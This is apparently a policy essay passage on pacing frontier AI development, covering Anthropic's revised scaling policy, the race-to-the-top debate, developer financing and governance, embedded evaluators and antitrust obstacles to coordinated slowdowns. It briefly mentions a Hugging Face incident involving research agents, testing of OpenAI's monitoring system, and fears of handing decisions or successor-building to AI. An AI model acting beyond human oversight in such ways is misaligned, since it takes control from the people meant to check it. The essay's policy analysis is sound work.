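Anthropic made the strictest promise and then withdrew it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. It originally also required Anthropic to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to comply. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that requirement with safeguards, published evaluations and risk reports, according to PC Gamer's *anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous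 ai development*. Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted from Axios in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*).

Defending the change, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A spokeswoman added that governments had come to favour competitiveness and that safety had made little progress in Washington, according to TBPN Digest's *anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026).

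Futurism answered that the new policy contradicts the company's reason for existing. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had made a similar complaint in 2025, arguing that Anthropic might have abandoned an early promise when it released Claude 4 Opus. The practical objection is that competition was predictable in 2023. If a promise to stop lapses when rivals press ahead, it gives the public little protection when the public is most likely to need it.

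Kaplan is right that if the leading company pauses alone, it delays the frontier by no more than its lead. The new condition accounts for this by tying restraint to Anthropic having a significant lead to give up. But the leading companies appear to be only weeks apart, so Anthropic could say at almost any time that its lead is not significant. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still postponed a training run because its security and alignment did not meet its own standard. The company can evidently hold back without a promise, but it can no longer assure others in advance that it will.

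### The case for staying in the race

If a developer can delay the frontier by only a few weeks, it might do more good by staying in front and influencing how others build AI. Amodei (2026) describes this as a middle way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless.

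Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". A careful company publishes its safety techniques so that others can copy them, and shows that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success. The strategy also relies on competition for staff. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few do so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

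Some evidence suggests that rivals follow when one developer adopts a safety measure. Other leading developers published their own safety frameworks after Anthropic published its scaling policy, and in September 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators. But a developer can adopt a framework without complying with it, and Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from its own policy after other developers had imitated it.

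A developer that is ahead can also use its lead to take more time on safety, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos. One that is behind may feel that it has to cut corners to catch up.

Dearnaley put the argument in numbers. Suppose the transition has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful developer gets there first, but only 60 percent if someone else does. A careful developer that was sure to win would then lower the chance by 20 points by dropping out.

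But no developer can be sure of winning. If the careful one has a one-in-three chance, its participation raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 percent to about 67 percent. That gain disappears if its participation also makes every developer hurry, and hurrying lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than seven points whoever wins. The case for staying therefore depends on how much safer the developer is, how likely it is to win, and how much faster the others go because of it. Nobody has measured any of the three, and a developer has an interest in estimates that favor staying.

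### The case against it

Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". By his account, a company can also set an example from second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and so draws others into racing on both. He thinks this is a poor trade because even Anthropic's safety standard is far too low.

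The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin made a related charge in October. He listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year, including signing compute deals worth $500 billion, forming a team to design its own chips, and letting its Claude models take on 26 percent of its research and development. He argued that if OpenAI had done the same, Anthropic's employees would have called it proof of greed. Amodei answered with a list of nine costly decisions he had made for safety, including delaying Mythos, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026).

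Both lists can be accurate. Anthropic has given up months of sales for safety, and it is also building as much capacity as it can. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the share filing as showing that the company's core business plan is to automate AI research, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Amodei draws a line at full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, and calls it dangerous for any company to do. Anthropic's business plan and pressure from competitors still require it to get closer to that line.

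Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slower development. If so, no American company is far enough ahead to slow down for that long, and neither is the United States. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because of authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that careful developers can make the risks very small.

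The disagreement between them is therefore mostly about how hard safety is. A leading developer can provide a few careful months at the right moment if that is all safety needs, but if it needs a decade, staying ahead mainly determines which company builds the system.

Amodei's promise to stop is meant to cover the possibility that he is wrong. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could not build AI safely, or why it would then stop. According to Curi and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Hubinger's statement doesn't trigger the promise, because an unsolved problem may still be solvable, but it raises the question of what would.

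### Whether developers plan to hand decisions to AI

A developer can slow down only while people still decide what it builds. In late 2026 critics began accusing AI companies of "handoverism", or planning to let AI systems take charge. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the main statements in the dispute.

On 25 November Axios reported that executives at other companies were objecting to the view, which its sources described as widespread at Anthropic, that people should let superintelligent systems have "some decision-making power". Critics told Axios that this was a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Amodei denied the accusation. Mowshowitz considers the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, and the only contrary evidence he found was one slide from a 2023 presentation. He also suspects that the charge came largely from OpenAI, a competitor.

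Part of the disagreement is about what "some decision-making power" means, because the Axios wording covers very different cases. A programmer who lets an AI agent choose how to fix a bug has already handed over a decision, and hardly anyone objects. Letting AI systems decide whether their own successors are safe, or how to run a country, is much more serious.

Leading researchers at both companies reject a general handover. Jan Leike of Anthropic disavowed what Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had called a "silent consensus" in favour of it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep them from becoming dangerous. But he thinks developers will lose control if they stay on their current path, and he knows of no good way to set or enforce the limit on progress that his approach requires.

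Altman and Brockman proposed such a limit in their November statement. A superintelligence could exceed human abilities only up to a cap, which developers would raise in steps as they proved they could handle the risks of the next level. They would start by showing that people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well it predicts the next piece of a text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. According to UA.News, the proposal also leaves out what would happen to a company that broke the cap.

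Mowshowitz accepts that most company leaders don't want a handover, but argues that they have no workable plan to avoid one. He thinks every alternative except not building superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon gave a reason to expect this instability. He wrote that betting on AI has been the best predictor of success for decades, so organisations with very different goals end up giving more of themselves to AI, even though it is easy to oppose a handover in principle.

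The selection argument also applies inside a company. If AI systems make research decisions faster than people, a developer that insists on human approval falls behind one that doesn't. Anthropic's 14-day rule counters this pressure a little by giving people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Until its rivals adopt the rule, Anthropic loses two weeks to them on each model.

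## Investors, boards and the pressure of money

A developer that delays a model still has to pay for its chips. Data centres take years to plan and build, so developers order compute long before they know what they will train on it. They raise the money by promising investors fast growth, and their suppliers borrow to build the capacity. None of these parties decides how fast AI should develop, but the developer ends up with bills it can pay only if it keeps growing.

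### Payments that continue during a delay

Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay regardless of business conditions, according to Yeni Şafak. Contracts that it can cancel or has only planned nearly double the total, which probably explains why other reports say almost $900 billion. Of the larger figure, over $70 billion falls due within twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030, and another $450 billion by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one supplier, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will receive about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity.

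Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). A year later both companies joined Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom in a private purchase of $26 billion of Anthropic shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. When Anthropic uses more compute, a supplier that owns shares profits from both its sales and its stake, so it has little reason to ask for a pause.

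A shortage of financing could also cause an unplanned slowdown. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that some suppliers depend on outside financing and may deliver capacity late, or not at all, without it. Nervous lenders could therefore delay frontier AI development for reasons unrelated to safety.

The Anthropic figures below come from the company's own disclosures, as reported by Rai in *Anthropic IPO* and by Israel National News. The OpenAI figures are less certain. The revenue figure, given in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), comes from an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters in October. Axios had reported almost $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources. The other two OpenAI figures, from Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*,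 are a year old.

| | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company, partly unaudited |
| Anthropic's revenue in October, as a yearly rate | $81 billion | Company |
| Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, January to September 2026 | About $14 billion | Company |
| Anthropic's compute commitments | Nearly $900 billion | Company, including contracts it may be able to cancel |
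| OpenAI's revenue in October, as a yearly rate | $50 billion | One unnamed source |
| OpenAI's compute commitments, December 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Press reports |
| OpenAI's expected operating loss in 2028 | $74 billion | Press reports of a company forecast |

### What six idle weeks cost

Suppose a developer spends $30 billion a year on compute and leaves all of it idle for six weeks. The cost is

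30 × 6/52 ≈ $3.5 billion

less the value of anything else the chips do in that time. A developer that delays only pre-training leaves far less idle. If pre-training takes 7 percent of its compute, as SemiAnalysis estimates for late 2026, the delay frees chips worth about $240 million, and the developer can use those to serve customers or for safety research.

Lost sales could cost much more. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October. If a delay stopped that growth for six weeks and growth then resumed at the same pace, revenue over the following year would be about $14 billion lower. This is a high estimate, because Anthropic would keep gaining customers for its existing models during the delay.

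Mowshowitz finds in Anthropic's share filing that the company had $131 billion on hand. Its share sales in November raised about $118 billion more before fees. Together, these sums are more than three times what it owes suppliers over the next twelve months. Mowshowitz attributes most of the $80 billion that Anthropic lost in the first half of 2026 to the rising value of its shares, which increased what it owed on notes that investors could convert into shares. This is a better explanation than Business Today's, which blames data-centre costs, because Anthropic spent only about $9 billion on compute in those months.

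The commitments therefore can't force Anthropic to hurry this winter, but they matter more over several years. To pay $450 billion by 2030, Anthropic would need over $110 billion a year, well above its current revenue, so a long pause would be much harder to finance than a short one.

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

A board of directors can order a company to accept such losses, and OpenAI's board had unusual freedom to do so. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity created a company to raise money, capped what investors could earn, and put the company under the charity's board. The directors' duty was to make sure AGI benefited humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

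On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of the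 four directors who had dismissed him.

The directors lost because the staff could take their skills to Microsoft, which had the chips to continue the work and already held rights to OpenAI's technology. No court or shareholder vote overruled the board. If it had shut OpenAI down, largely the same people might have carried on elsewhere. Employees also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many were loyal to Altman or angry that the directors explained so little, and nobody can tell how much each motive mattered.

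The crisis did not directly test whether a board can slow AI down. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Directors who showed their staff evidence of a specific danger might get more support than these directors did.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

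In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the charity's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the charity in control. The revised restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. It turned the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors got the rest.

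The attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, set several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model.
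- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI can't drop these conditions as easily as a voluntary promise, because public officials hold it to them. But almost the same people sat on both boards at first, so the Foundation was not a very independent check. The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, not training. The conditions also don't stop staff from leaving, the threat that defeated the board in 2023.

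### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but divides power differently. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five main kinds of share:

| Shares | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a majority of the board | None |
| Class F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None |
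| Class E | Other employees | A few limited matters | None |
| Class A | The public and other investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The trustees, who include the former central banker Ben Bernanke, are meant to be independent and to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Public shareholders will have votes, although the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that they will have "zero voice". The founders can always outvote them, so investors can't replace the board for delaying a model.

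The trustees could elect directors who favoured a delay that the founders opposed. But Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders own about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers. The listing has also made thousands of current and former employees rich on paper. As at OpenAI in 2023, the people best able to resist the board would lose money if the share price fell.

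### What public benefit status permits

Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They are allowed to delay a profitable model for safety even if the delay permanently costs shareholders money.

The directors of a public benefit corporation may also release the model. Delaware law protects any balance they strike between profit and other interests if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over that balance, so a member of the public who fears the model cannot.

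Anthropic leaves itself the same freedom in its prospectus. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company tells investors that safety measures may slow it down, but also that it may develop models too quickly to put adequate safety measures in place. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will pace its work only if the whole industry does. Investors also have a weaker case for suing over a delay if the company told them it might happen.

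In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus, written for the public. The law requires a prospectus in order to protect people who buy shares, so one written for the public would need its own legal basis.

### How investors reacted to a delay

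Anthropic (2026) priced its offering on 18 November at $83 a share for 980 million shares, for a total of $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to the founders. Trading began on 19 November. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had bought another 147 million shares, raising the total to $93.5 billion.

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model, the company's shares rose 15.9 percent, from $91.88 to $106.45. That added about $190 billion to its market value, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). The article also lists other possible causes, including rumours of strong November sales and the shares' entry into the MSCI stock indexes that day. The shares had already risen by more than 10 percent in the previous session, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest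 price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious threat to the company, though the rise doesn't show that they welcomed it.

Investors reacted very differently to signs of slower growth. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a company briefing on its finances later that month, they lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, The Paypers reports. The Business Times' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* puts the price after the first day at about 40 times the past year's sales and quotes an analyst who considered the growth plan "largely priced in". A delay long enough to slow sales could therefore be very expensive for shareholders. The founders could still impose one, but raising money and keeping employees whose pay depends on the shares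 would become harder.

OpenAI has postponed its own listing until at least 2027. Business Today reports that Altman gave safety as the reason, while Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wants to see how the market receives Anthropic. As a private company, OpenAI avoids the pressure of a daily share price, but it still has to satisfy the private investors it is asking for more money.

### Investors who own the whole market

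Index funds and large pension funds own shares in almost every listed company, so they would lose money on their other shares if one developer caused a catastrophe. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and racing would add $0.3 trillion to its value, but might cause a catastrophe that bankrupts it and halves the value of all other companies, which are together worth $60 trillion. An investor who owns only the developer gains on average as long as the added chance of catastrophe is below 17 percent. An investor who owns the same fraction of every company loses on average once that chance exceeds about 1 percent.

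The largest index fund managers have occasionally used their power over companies. In 2021 they helped a small investment firm, Engine No. 1, win three seats on ExxonMobil's board in a dispute over the company's climate strategy. They have not used that power to make AI developers slow down. Founders control most of the votes at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, and OpenAI has no public shareholders. An index fund also can't easily refuse to invest, because it has to buy whatever its index contains.

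Fund managers also have legal reasons for caution. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production in breach of competition law. Fund managers that jointly put pressure on AI developers could face similar claims.

These investors may not even want a slowdown. If AI makes the rest of the economy more productive, they profit from that as well. Even an investor who expected a catastrophe to end humanity would have little financial reason to sell, because no one would be left to collect on a bet that it would happen.

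### Insurers

Insurers have made dangerous technologies safer before. In the nineteenth century, companies that insured steam boilers sent engineers to inspect them, because each explosion they prevented saved them from paying a claim. An AI insurer could make AI safer by charging careful developers lower premiums.

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A fair insurance premium would be $10 billion a year. If a six-week pause for safety work halved the risk for the following year, the premium would fall by $5 billion, more than the $3.5 billion cost of idle compute in the earlier example. Ignoring lost sales, the pause would pay for itself.

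In practice insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims related to AI from ordinary business policies. An exclusion doesn't stop a developer that can legally operate without cover. A law could require cover, as American law does for nuclear plants, but reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, could not pay for the catastrophe in the example. Worldwide, they had less than $1 trillion of capital between them in 2025. An insurer would also have to estimate the risk without any past claims, and a developer would dispute any figure that made its premium unaffordable.

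## Agreements between rival developers and competition law

A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals. It can avoid most of that risk by making a conditional commitment, which is a promise to slow down if the others do too. If they refuse, the developer is free to carry on as before.

In the earlier example of two states, at C = 1, a state that promises to pause only if its rival does gets 0.5 if the rival pauses. If the rival refuses, the state gets 0.275 instead of the 0.08 it would get by pausing alone. The promise is safe only if the state can quickly detect cheating, because otherwise it may be pausing alone without knowing it.

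When there are several developers, one's refusal to slow down can keep the others from slowing down, even if they are willing. Suppose Anthropic would slow down if OpenAI did, OpenAI would if Google did, and Google would if Meta did. All four slow down if Meta agrees, but if it refuses, Google does not slow down, so OpenAI does not, and neither does Anthropic.

Developers have hinted at such promises, as Hassabis did in January 2026, but haven't agreed on how much to slow down or how to check that everyone has. They also worry about competition law (antitrust law in the United States). *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working with competitors could attract regulators' attention, and reports that Anthropic had asked for official guidance on what the law permits. In 2026, when Anthropic raised the possibility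 of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as companies used it to build its own successors. He also cited the Hugging Face break-in. He thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them to improve alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

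1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training processes.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

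Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step, admitting evaluators, whatever its rivals did. The company could do this alone because, unlike limiting progress, it doesn't require slower training. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let rival developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

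Altman agreed about pacing in a reply the same day and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis endorsed a version of the proposal within hours, Miller reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

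The idea already had support inside the companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that 1,224 employees had signed a letter calling for the ability to pace frontier AI development. But Musk promised nothing, and Altman's only specific promise concerned evaluators. Neither said how much his company would slow down or under what conditions.

### What has happened to the promise of evaluators

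Anthropic has largely carried out its promise. In October it gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

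Evaluators at lower levels get less. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture appears not to meet.

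METR has fewer obvious conflicts of interest, though The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR was also willing to publish unwelcome findings about a developer in October, after it and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system.

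OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the groups credible choices but argues that the agreements give them less access than employees have. In his review of Amodei's November essay, he writes that neither company has fully provided employee-level access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

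The degree of access matters because dangerous behaviour can appear long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the facts support its argument. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95 percent of the agents in that incident ran an internal research model.

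These evaluators check safety practices, but a developer that had agreed to slow down would want to know how fast its rivals were training. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could confirm to each that the other was keeping to a limit, without revealing technical secrets. But under American law, passing such assurances between competitors could be evidence of an illegal agreement.

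### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors as unlawful in themselves, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Companies can't defend these by pointing to good effects, and executives who make them can go to prison.

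Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved the benefit in a less restrictive way.

| | Sharing safety tests | Agreeing to train more slowly |
|---|---|---|
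| What each developer still decides alone | What to build, when to release it and what to charge | Its prices and customers, but not how fast it improves |
| How a court would probably judge it | Under the rule of reason | Possibly as unlawful in itself, as a limit on output |
| Best defence | Every developer's product becomes safer | The agreement is too unusual to condemn without a full analysis |
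| Main weakness | Talks could spread to release dates or prices | Customers get better models later |

Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) summarises legal opinions on safety cooperation and on agreements to slow innovation. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing and sharing information about threats lawful. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), agree that developers need no exemption to cooperate on safety. But Vinson & Elkins warns that an agreement to slow innovation is close to the core of what the law forbids, and that the rule of reason is a fragile defence for it.

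These opinions are compatible because they concern different kinds of conduct. Amodei's second step includes both. Common safety standards could leave each company free to set its own speed, but limits on progress could not.

Past cases suggest that good intentions would not protect a slowdown from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that companies can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, which is very close to the argument for slowing AI development. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers, who settled, of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. Their delay harmed the public, whereas AI developers would be slowing down to protect it, but both involve rivals agreeing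 to improve their products more slowly.

An offer to a competitor can break the law even if it is made in public. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, an advertising company, told investors that it would stop undercutting its only major rival, but would resume the price war if the rival did not respond in kind. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A developer's commitment to slow down if its rivals do the same would have the same form. The condition protects the developer from being the only one to slow down, but it also makes the commitment look like an offer to a competitor.

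Companies may still watch their rivals and independently decide to match what they do, which is how the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace themselves without a government. They would have to be careful how they showed one another what they were doing.

### The lawsuit against four developers

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a proposed class action, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly. They want a court order against the agreement and triple damages, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The people who may have been harmed are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

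The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

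Lehane's statement is the plaintiffs' strongest evidence that the companies did more than express similar opinions. But if the work Lehane described was safety research, it was probably lawful. As acceptance of an offer, "Dario is right" is very vague, and the offer itself contained no speed limit. Amodei also used much of his essay to ask for government action, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask for regulation, even if the regulation would help them against competitors.

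The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement harmed them. The known pauses of 2026 were short, and the defendants released several new models that autumn. A subscriber would find it hard to prove how much better a model would have been without the agreement.

The case is still at an early stage. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be this case. Three days later, Legal 500 wrote that a San Francisco judge still had to answer the central question.

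Even if the plaintiffs lose, the suit gives executives a reason to say less in public about slowing down. This makes conditional commitments harder to establish, because a developer can't respond to a rival's promise unless it knows about it.

### Legal ways to coordinate

A group of developers can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advice. A favourable letter would remove much of the risk of prosecution, but private plaintiffs like those in the Buist case could still sue.

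The agencies can also publish general guidance. In 2014 they announced that companies could usually share information about hacking threats without breaching antitrust law, and in 2015 Congress made this a legal exemption. This is a useful precedent for sharing safety tests, but it offers little help with an agreement to slow AI development, because companies that exchange warnings about hackers don't agree to improve their products more slowly.

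The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and companies that notify the government in advance owe only actual rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for pacing agreements. The act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project, as a training limit would.

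A new exemption from Congress would give a voluntary pact the strongest protection, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest a way to organise safety talks without one. An American exemption would also have no force abroad. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

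A government mandate largely avoids the competition law problem, because developers that are all ordered by law to slow down don't have to make an agreement with one another. A mandate also binds a company that would refuse to join a pact, as Meta might. Amodei called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method for this reason, and in November he outlined legislation. He proposed voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass.

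### The White House accord

On 29 September, eleven days after the lawsuit began, President Trump brought together Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

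The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Legal 500 notes that it also gives the companies no immunity. The president was asking them to regulate themselves together while consumers were suing four of them for allegedly agreeing on voluntary standards. It would be awkward for his Justice Department to prosecute them for cooperating on audits, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

The accord may still help spread safety practices. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside evaluators as fulfilling the accord. He suspects that the company was replacing Altman's stronger promise with a weaker one, since it did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators before the accord existed. In his November essay, Amodei credits the accord only with advocating similar steps across the industry.

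None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may train its models or makes one company's restraint depend on another's. This may explain why Meta could sign even though Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown.

### Whether a pact would protect the leaders

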